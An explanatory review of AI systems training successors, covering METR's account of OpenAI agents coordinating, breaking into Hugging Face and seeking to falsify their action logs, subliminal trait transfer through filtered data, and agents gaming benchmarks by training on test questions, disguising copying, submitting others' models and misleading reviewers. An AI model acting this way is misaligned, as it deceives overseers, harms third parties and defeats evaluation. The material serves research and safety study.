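In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents did and why. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts.

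OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. An estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. They soon worked out what the proof should be, but they concluded from a paper about the benchmark that a scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal solutions.

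The agents were partly wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not included the check they feared, so they could have passed by submitting the proof. Because they believed the check existed, they studied ways to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample were interested in doing this, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. Stricter grading may therefore lead to more elaborate cheating if an agent can alter the evidence that the grader uses.

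The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but still pursued a passing score. Training with exploitable graders could produce this behaviour, but the incident does not show that it did. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The situation also encouraged cheating, because many tasks had no honest solution and agents asked one another for help. One researcher told METR that some training had taught agents to collaborate, which could explain why so many joined in.

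To identify the cause, researchers would need to compare how versions of the model with and without particular kinds of training behave in the same situation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to check whether specific reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues offer indirect evidence from an Anthropic model they call Hacker-Opus. The version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, which makes reward hacking a plausible cause of the misbehaviour in recent incidents. But a model that researchers trained to cheat may differ from OpenAI's agents.

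METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and could not rule out that it misled them. About 5% of the agents involved ran on that same model, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR did not examine whether the research model might have influenced released models indirectly, for example by generating their training data.

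### A preference hidden in numbers

A developer who used a flawed model's output as training data could remove every example that showed the flaw. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described, suggests that this may not be enough. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models as follows:

1. They told a teacher model, in its system prompt, that it loved a certain animal.
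2. They asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. They discarded every continuation that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned the student, which was the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining continuations.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal with 50 different prompts, 100 times each.

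Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in Qwen2.5-7B and several OpenAI models. Nief and colleagues later trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the best training settings, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The student had trained with Qwen's usual system prompt, and when the researchers removed that prompt for the test, the share was only 12.9%. Preferences for some animals never transferred.

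The teacher wrote only one short line at a time, so a builder needs almost no agency to pass on a trait. The filter worked as intended, but the data contained no words about animals to remove. The trait affected which numbers the teacher chose, and this can't be seen in any single list.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of the signal comes from how often each number appears. They took lists from an unbiased model and replaced each number with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often the biased teacher had used it. In small Pythia models, these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, so the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must also matter there.

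Rewriting the examples may not help either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits still passed to the student after faithful paraphrasing, and even when the text's meaning contradicted them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found, in tests that included 30 favourite colours, that students can also acquire traits similar to the teacher's. Testing only for the teacher's exact preference could miss these similar traits.

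### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a teacher model and a student model that start from the same weights. A simplified version shows why the content of the examples doesn't have to matter.

Suppose training for some trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's output for any input then changes by about JΔ, where J contains the gradients that show how each weight affects the output. A student with the original weights takes one small step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If the loss is half the squared difference between their outputs, the student's weights change by

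ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point in a similar direction:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result cannot be negative, whatever the input is. If the teacher's change reduced its error on a task such as answering "owl", a small enough step by the student also reduces that error or leaves it about the same.

For example, suppose the response to a number prompt depends on two weights, with gradients of 2 and 1. The teacher's training raised these weights by 0.1 and 0.3, which raised its output by 0.5. With η = 0.1, training the student to copy the teacher's new output raises the student's weights by 0.1 and 0.05. If the second weight also affects what the model says about owls, the student's answers about owls also shift slightly.

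A student with different starting weights has different gradients, and the same weight may play a different role, so the result could be positive or negative. The theorem also covers only small steps and gives no minimum size for the effect. It assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but the teacher in the number experiment only had a different prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) helps explain that case. It found that a trait transferred only if researchers could also produce it by adding a certain pattern to the model's internal activity, so the prompt may act like a small change in the weights.

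### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* also reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models. After a Qwen student learned from an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers, it named tigers in 2.6% of its answers, compared with 8.4% before training. Preferences for cats and dogs did not transfer from OLMo to Qwen either, and none of the three preferences transferred from Qwen to OLMo.

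Tang and colleagues did find some transfer between different models. They ran thousands of trials with varied settings and counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded every control student's. The last column of the table shows the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among only the students that exceeded every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise |
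|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Teacher and student therefore do not strictly need to share starting weights. Sharing them made transfer much stronger in Pythia models. In OLMo models trained on different text, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage, although transfer was still strongest when teacher and student were the same model. More data can partly make up for differences between models. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of GPT from its output. A Gemma student trained on 100,000 of these examples then ranked GPT first when asked which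 model it was.

Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues observed the effect when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't required, though it may strengthen the effect in some models.

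Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred more consistently, and with less training, when the student wrote the text and the teacher's probabilities guided its training, a method similar to the one Thinking Machines describes. A few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Filtering the text can't remove the trait with this method, because the signal is in the teacher's probabilities. Removing animal names from the comparison of teacher and student probabilities sharply reduced the effect, but did not eliminate it when teacher and student were the same model.

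Developers often train a successor on the output of a model with the same starting weights, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1 on R1-Zero's solutions. However, most of these experiments concern simple preferences, such as a fondness for wolves, which are much easier to define and measure than a tendency to deceive.

### Different checks for each problem

To find a faulty grader, developers can have people or agents try to cheat before training starts, as DeepSeek's inspecting agents do, and read the attempts that earn high scores during training. They can also keep the final tests where the trained agent cannot change them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a study in which 72% of cheating attempts included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. A monitor that reads this reasoning could catch many of these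 attempts, but would probably miss those without a justification. Golechha and colleagues also found that some models worked through a problem honestly in their reasoning and then cheated. This happened more often when a stronger penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

Even a perfect grader would miss a trait hidden in a teacher's data, because a correct solution can pass every test and still transmit the trait to the student. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing a teacher built on a different base model from the student's. They can also train a second student on output from a teacher without the suspected trait and compare the two students, which is how Tang and colleagues measured transfer. The comparison should include prompts that resemble the training data, since the trait may appear only on those.

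Newer methods detect or limit changes inside the student model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the changes LoRA makes to a model, without access to the training data. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) adds a training penalty that limits movement towards a trait, and reports that this suppressed the transfer while preserving performance on the intended task. Such a penalty seems to require knowing which trait to limit.

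### Whether models are cheating less

Reward hacking may be manageable if better environments and training can keep it rare. Barber and Denain write that models had become better at avoiding it over the previous year, although their interviewees still considered it a top concern. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives some figures for impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating.

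| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use, no instruction about cheating | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than the older Opus 4.6 in all four tests and responded better to instructions not to cheat, while Opus 4.6 cheated more in computer tasks when told not to. But Mythos Preview still cheated on more than a third of the coding problems when it wasn't told not to.

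Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, found the opposite trend when it tested coding benchmarks. It compared each model's score under standard conditions with its score under stricter ones that limited access to known fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2% under standard conditions and 82.0% under the stricter ones. Cursor concluded that reward hacking was far more common in newer, more sophisticated models than in older ones, though GPT models did not show the same increase. Both findings can be right, because a model may cheat less often on impossible tasks and still be better at finding published answers. MIRI adds that several sources report exploits that involve more steps than earlier ones.

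Better checks on environments also leave some flaws. If 0.8% of tasks leak their answer or have a shortcut, as in WorkFactory after repair, a training set as large as DeepSeek-V3.2's would contain about 680 such tasks. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve and training runs grow. They recommend that developers search environments for exploits, monitor training transcripts, and use inoculation prompting to limit the harm from any remaining cheating.

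## Automated post-training: agents that run the training of other models

In the projects at DeepSeek and Meta, people designed the training procedure, and models supplied the grades, examples or tasks. An agent can also run the procedure itself, choosing the data, writing the training code, testing the resulting model and deciding what to change next.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can post-train other models. Each agent received a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and had ten hours on one H100 graphics processor to raise its score on a single test as much as possible. Pairing four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with seven tests made 28 such jobs. The agents had internet access and a script that ran the test, but no starting code, no training data and nobody to ask. The rules forbade them to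 train on the test's questions, change the script or submit a different model. Another agent then checked the code from each run, and any run that broke the rules on data or models received the base model's score.

In one job, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It searched for a public dataset and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first training run, on about 203,000 examples, would have taken nearly 15 hours and timed out. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing file that stopped the trained model from loading, then trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The job took 104 turns and cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees.

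The overall score is a weighted average, in which each test's weight is proportional to

1 ÷ (official score − base score).

The official score is that of the same model after its developers trained it to follow instructions. The difference is 83.5 points for function calling, which requires a model to turn a request into a correctly written tool call, and 27.7 points for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A point gained on GPQA therefore counts three times as much as a point gained on function calling.

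The base models averaged 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%. Much of its gain may have come from teaching the models to present their answers properly, because the base models scored 18.1% without further training when given worked examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues expected that better formatting and instruction-following alone could raise the score to around 30%.

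The science questions each have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The base models scored only 8.5% because they often failed to answer in the required form. Opus 4.6 raised their score to 25.5%, about the same as guessing, while the official versions averaged 36.2%.

Results were much better on function calling, where scores rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's official version. Function calling is easy to teach from examples because it has an exact format and clear right answers. The comparison also favours the agent, which trained the model for one test, while Google had to make a model that could also chat, reason and write code.

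All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always after fine-tuning. The agents spent most of their effort revising the data and settings. The scaffold had a large effect on scores. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one.

### Training on the test

When Rank and colleagues extended the benchmark to more agents, their judge flagged 23 cases of training on test data across five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions as training data. Others copied questions into their scripts and labelled them synthetic. Opus 4.6 once renamed the functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to see. Kimi K2.5's attempts at fine-tuning produced garbage, and it then submitted the official version of Qwen3-1.7B as its own work.

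GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a different rule, which barred it from using OpenAI's models to generate training data. It noted this rule early in one run but used the models anyway about four and a half hours later, after several training runs had failed. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then.

Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags, so capability cannot be the only cause.

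Some violations may have been mistakes. The function-calling test has a public data file labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on it. The flagged runs received the base model's score, so they did not inflate the average, but the judge could have missed other violations.

### Newer models and better scaffolds

Later agents scored much higher. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists scores of 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for its own team of agents, which all run on the open model GLM-5.2. A planning agent picks promising methods from a library of more than 300 papers. One agent then proposes an experiment, another carries it out, and a critic compares the result with an earlier one.

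Each experiment changes only one part of the training. If an agent adds new data and changes the training method at the same time, and the score rises by three points, the agent can't tell whether both changes helped or one raised the score by five points and the other lowered it by two.

The table shows scores averaged over the four base models.

| Test | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Official versions |
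|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5% | 75.9% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics | 20.4% | 41.0% | 69.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Python functions | 12.8% | 24.7% | 64.0% | 59.0% | 71.5% |
| Science questions | 8.5% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 18.8% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 34.7% | 70.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 11.4% | 29.2% |
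| Weighted average | 7.5% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 39.0% | 51.1% |

The agents had overtaken the official versions on function calling but remained far behind on competition mathematics and creative writing. With SmolLM3-3B as the base model, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.5% on function calling, compared with 84.0% for the official version, but 36.5% overall, compared with 44.8%.

GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in an ordinary scaffold, so the team structure seems to have added about seven points. In a test on one base model, removing the planning stage lowered the score by 5.3 points, and allowing several changes per experiment lowered it by 3.6.

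TrainExplorer's lead of 2.8 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, because the scores for general-purpose agents came from PostTrainBench's public results rather than new runs. The system also keeps whichever model scores highest on the test during its search, which favours lucky results. In one search, its best score on competition mathematics was 33.3%, but none of its final models averaged more than 26.7% when tested again.

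People can also build their own experience into the scaffold. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) gave agents fixed procedures for preparing data, training, testing and planning. For example, an agent had to do a small trial run before a full one and inspect 15 randomly chosen answers after each test. These procedures raised GPT-5.4's score from 23.2% to 26.9% and the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 12.1% to 19.6%. *TrainExplorer* lists 19.0% rather than 23.2% for GPT-5.4 without the procedures, another sign that differences of a few points between studies mean little.

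In all these experiments, the agents trained models far smaller than themselves. The results show that an agent can do much of the work of post-training, but not whether it can produce a successor more capable than itself.

### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader task at Anthropic. The agents had to invent training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour without making a model less capable. The study covered ten kinds of failure:

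- deception;
- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief;
- jailbreaks, in which a model complies with a disguised harmful request;
- prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes;
- power seeking;
- hallucination;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper. Once a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared the result with the others. Most methods trained the small model on selected or altered versions of its own answers. The rules forbade copying answers from Claude or any larger model, so the gains did not come from distillation.

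The agents tried to improve three to five tests at once. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the share closed on each test, which rewards balanced improvement. Closing half of the gap on each of two tests gives 0.5, but closing 90% on one and 10% on the other gives only 0.3.

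For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they still helped. The methods also reduced the unwanted behaviour in nearly all conversations staged by Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke another into misbehaving.

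The methods lowered instruction-following scores in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the check for general ability did not catch these losses. A method failed the check only if its loss was clearly larger than chance could explain, which with 200 test prompts meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six researchers' methods.

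The comparison favored the agents. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability. Where every human idea had scored zero, the agents needed only a score above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

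Starting the agents from a human idea did not help either. They did about as well in 30 such runs as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. When five agents each started from a different idea for preventing jailbreaks, within about 20 attempts their methods had become as similar to each other as those of other teams. *TrainExplorer* attributes poor results to this kind of narrowing, but Chen and colleagues found no link between how varied the agents' methods were and how well the agents did.

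A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 recorded attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues excluded it. The true number may be higher, because Opus 4.8 was the model behind the agents and also made the final decision on each suspected case.

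### Sonnet 5 and the early Opus 4.8

In the main study, a strong Claude model trained much weaker open models. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the early Opus scores 158. Digital Trends also describes Sonnet as the weaker model.

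The early Opus had been trained on some examples of good behaviour but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could create training data for it but could not change the training method. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 datasets. The best contained around 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public data. Training on it brought the early Opus to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

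A weaker model therefore improved a stronger one, but only in a limited sense. The difference in capability was small, and Sonnet changed how Opus behaved without being asked to make it more capable. Like stronger models trained by weak graders, Opus may have needed only a signal about which of its existing abilities to use. The 65% may also be too favourable, because Sonnet chose its data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

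### What people still decided

People made most of the decisions that set these projects' direction. Rank and colleagues chose the base models, the tests and the time limit. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures and read roughly 25 questions and 25 answers from each candidate test to check that it measured the right behaviour. They also decided what agents were not allowed to do and how much loss of general ability to accept. According to Digital Trends, people also supplied the computing power and judged whether the results were good enough.

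Developers' accounts suggest a similar division of work, although they are self-reported and describe different things. Rank and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the model sped up certain tasks but did not yet automate the work of an entry-level researcher. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from within Anthropic, reports that Claude does most of the transcript reading and that Anthropic's models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas.

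Neither account measures how much research a model leads. A model could read every transcript in a project while people choose the question, design the experiment and interpret the results. It could also lead many small experiments, as Opus 4.8 did, within a project that people planned. A figure for research led by models therefore means little without a definition of "led" and a statement of who rated the work.

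### Errors that nobody notices

Better performance on tests may not be enough if agents take over research whose results are hard to check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

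Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is judging from an honesty test how a much more capable model would behave when it could do serious harm. Developers can't safely put the model in that situation to find out. If they train agents on human approval instead, the agents learn to produce research that looks right to people, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss.

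People can also make errors when they combine sound results. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous trait. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 20%. Wrongly treating the tests as independent could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 600.

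Human research has the same problems, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with agents. Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and they may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, but here a developer might discover one only after releasing a dangerous model.

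The study of automated alignment researchers partly answers this objection, because its unseen tests and Petri audits can expose a method that only looks good on the tests it trained for. One experiment shows why these checks matter. When agents tried to reduce prompt injection using a single test, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second test and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

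But this safeguard works only for failures that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public tests for this reason, and say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Other research groups built most of the unseen tests. But Chen and colleagues chose each one to target the same kind of failure as the tests the agents knew about, so a mistaken idea of what to measure could affect both sets of tests. A failure that appears only in more capable models may have no test.

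*Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful. It expects automated researchers to emerge through many small improvements, which would let developers adapt their safeguards along the way. It acknowledges that tasks such as judging which research is worth doing could become a bottleneck, and suggests training models on examples of good research judgement or letting them try many more ideas. But trying more ideas helps only if someone can tell which ones worked, and the examples have to come from people whose judgement Bowkis and colleagues consider unreliable on the hardest of these tasks.

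## Whether weakly agentic systems can produce strongly agentic ones

A developer that keeps its current systems weakly agentic may still use them to train a successor that is not. The argument that this could lead to strongly agentic systems has four steps:

1. A system with little agency can grade attempts, write examples or build practice environments, because each of these jobs is short or can be split into short ones.
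2. Training on this material can make another system more agentic than the one that supplied it.
3. Such gains can add up, within one long training run or over several generations, until a system is strongly agentic.
4. The dangers of strong agency can therefore arrive before any strongly agentic system exists to build one.

Step 3 is easy to overlook. A successor that can work for two hours is more agentic than a builder that could manage only one, but it still needs a lot of supervision.

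The evidence for step 1 is strongest for grading. The judge in Constitutional AI answered one multiple-choice question at a time, and DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier read one proof at a time. Building environments required more agency, although DeepSeek-V3.2's builder solved only 12% of its own tasks on the first attempt.

Self-play SWE-RL is some of the most direct evidence for step 2, because its model became 10.4 points better at repairing software by practising on bugs it had written. AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1 also surpassed the models they started from, but at board games and written reasoning. Researchers dispute whether R1's kind of training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, though greater reliability alone can let an agent complete longer tasks. FireAct and the experiments on automated post-training are weaker evidence for step 2, since the builder was usually stronger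 than the model it trained.

Step 3 has the least support. The model collapse experiments show that repeated training can make models worse when nothing checks the data, and performance levelled off in several self-play projects. Research on reward hacking and subliminal learning concerns step 4 because it shows what else a successor may learn along with its skills.

### Development without a central agent

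*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) made nearly the same argument before language models could build environments. It pointed out that developers already divide the work of building AI into tasks such as choosing components, preparing data and testing results. Specialised systems could take over these tasks one by one, and each improved system would become a tool for the next round. AI could then improve quickly without any one system improving itself, and agents would be "useful products, not necessary components" of this process. Many researchers at the time instead expected very capable AI to come from a single agent that kept rewriting itself.

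Drexler also distinguishes a reinforcement learning system from the agent it trains. The training program gives out rewards and updates the agent, but it does not seek rewards itself. It can also pool experience from many agents, and his example is self-driving cars that learn from the whole fleet's driving. If N agents share their experience, they collect a given amount in 1/N of the time.

Many short runs by weak systems can train one stronger system, partly because training pools the runs. But a thousand one-hour runs do not contain an example of a plan carried through for a thousand hours. The successor would have to learn to do that by trying longer tasks or by combining skills from short ones.

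Drexler thought developers had little practical reason to build open-ended, self-modifying agents, because bounded services could do the same work. Task-focused agents, such as today's coding agents, fit this view well. But he accepted that the services could also build dangerous agents, and he expected somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevented it. He hoped that capable services for monitoring and containing such agents would already exist by then. He therefore largely accepted the argument, but was more optimistic about how prepared the world would be.

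### Why developers want agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) gives two reasons to expect agents to replace tools that only advise people. The first is economic. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, a faster AI can at most double the system's speed. As the AI gets faster, the person's share of the delay grows, and so does the pressure to remove the person.

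The second reason is that agents learn better than tools. Choosing which example to study or which experiment to run is itself an action. Branwen imagines a dataset of random robot-arm movements, which would probably contain no successful grips. A robot that tries its best movement, sees the result and tries a better one can make progress. Branwen writes that a tool that learns only from a fixed dataset "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps".

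Branwen's own example of AlphaGo suggests that this is compatible with step 2. AlphaGo's network first learned only to predict human moves, then became superhuman through self-play. Ordinary code ran the games and recorded the results, so the network did not have to organise its own training. A weakly agentic builder may therefore be able to produce a strongly agentic successor if the successor can act during training.

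Joseph Carlsmith, then at the research and grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines the agents that concern him more narrowly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an agentic planner makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. A system that merely writes a business plan on request does not qualify. He gives three reasons to expect planners with a broad understanding of the world:

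- they are useful for many valuable tasks;
- training them may be the cheapest way to automate those tasks;
- planning may emerge in capable systems even if nobody intended it.

The second reason applies even if nobody wants a planner for its own sake. Carlsmith compares this to a market for tables in which flammable wood is the cheapest material. Buyers aren't looking for flammable tables, but their demand for tables still creates an incentive to make flammable ones.

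He puts the most weight on usefulness, but warns that people have often wrongly predicted which human abilities an AI will need for a task. Self-driving cars, for example, needed less general understanding than one might have expected. He would find it reassuring if planners proved unnecessary for most valuable work.

Carlsmith also describes how systems that are not agentic planners could together form one. To automate a chief executive's planning, a developer could use one system to propose plans, another to predict their effect on earnings, a third to predict whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system would pursue the company's earnings within those legal and ethical limits, although no single part does. Combining the systems requires no training, but a developer could then train one model on the combined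 system's work, as in iterated amplification.

### From answering questions to acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" designed to have no agency. It would explain observations and estimate how likely different answers are, without pursuing goals in the world. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, its goal-directedness, and its *affordances*, the range of actions open to it.

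They acknowledge that a user could turn even this system into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. A scaffold does essentially the same for a language model. The short essay *Tools want to become agents* adds that a system may recommend this change itself. If a user asks for the best plan their resources allow, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let the AI act.

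Bengio and colleagues also want to use a Scientist AI to help build smarter systems, which they consider particularly dangerous to do with agents. Their proposal supports step 1, since it gives a non-agentic system an important role in AI development. A non-agentic builder may be safer, but that does not guarantee that the system it helps build will be safe. They therefore also call for technical guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent misuse.

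Most of these works are about tools that people turn into agents. Only Drexler describes in detail how limited systems could share the work of developing new ones. More recent writing discusses training directly, including Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026), which describes a scenario in which AI automates its own research, then generates the data and environments for the next generation of models.

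### Builders that were already agents

One objection is that the builders of 2025 and 2026 were too agentic to test the argument. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2's builder and the bug writer in Self-play SWE-RL both used tools over many steps. These results might show only that agents can train somewhat better agents.

Most of the jobs that models did to train a successor required much less agency than the successor gained. SWE-smith needed only one prompt to plant a bug, and judge models can train research agents without doing any research. Developers can also break environment building into smaller jobs for separate models, as DeepSeek did for V4.1-Flash, though some of those jobs still took many steps.

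A direct test would limit the builder, for example to ten steps without internet access, and train a successor on what the builder produces. Researchers could then compare the longest tasks that the two systems complete reliably. None of the ten cases included such a test, so they do not show how little agency a builder can have and still produce a more agentic successor.

Even if building good environments requires moderate agency, moderately agentic systems could still produce strongly agentic successors. But limits on existing systems would then be more useful. A cap of ten steps, for example, would disrupt the building of complex environments but would hardly affect a judge that scores one answer at a time.

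### The people in the process

A second objection is that people, who are strongly agentic, did much of the work. They chose the objectives, wrote the training algorithms, supplied the processors and decided when a result was good enough. Even in PostTrainBench, where agents ran the training, people set the target.

This is a good reason not to treat the cases as evidence that AI can be developed without people. But the argument is only that no strongly agentic *AI* is needed, and every developer already employs people. Drexler expects their work to shift over time from technical details to describing tasks and judging results. Carlsmith adds that giving a person one part of a process changes little if that part does not constrain the whole. For example, an employee might approve every training run without examining the tasks.

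People could also refuse to train a more agentic successor, so their involvement gives developers and governments a chance to stop the process. Whether they would refuse depends on their incentives. Bengio and colleagues argue that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems, and Branwen's point about speed may explain why.

### Competence without goals

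A third objection is that the successors became better at long tasks, while many of the feared dangers come from systems with goals of their own. Drexler notes that a reward in reinforcement learning guides training and need not become something the trained agent wants. Carlsmith likewise allows for a planner that has objectives only once someone gives it a task. A successor could work on a project for a week without having any aim beyond that project.

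*Aren't AIs just tools?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. But o1 was still pursuing its assigned task, so the example is better evidence of persistence than of an independent goal.

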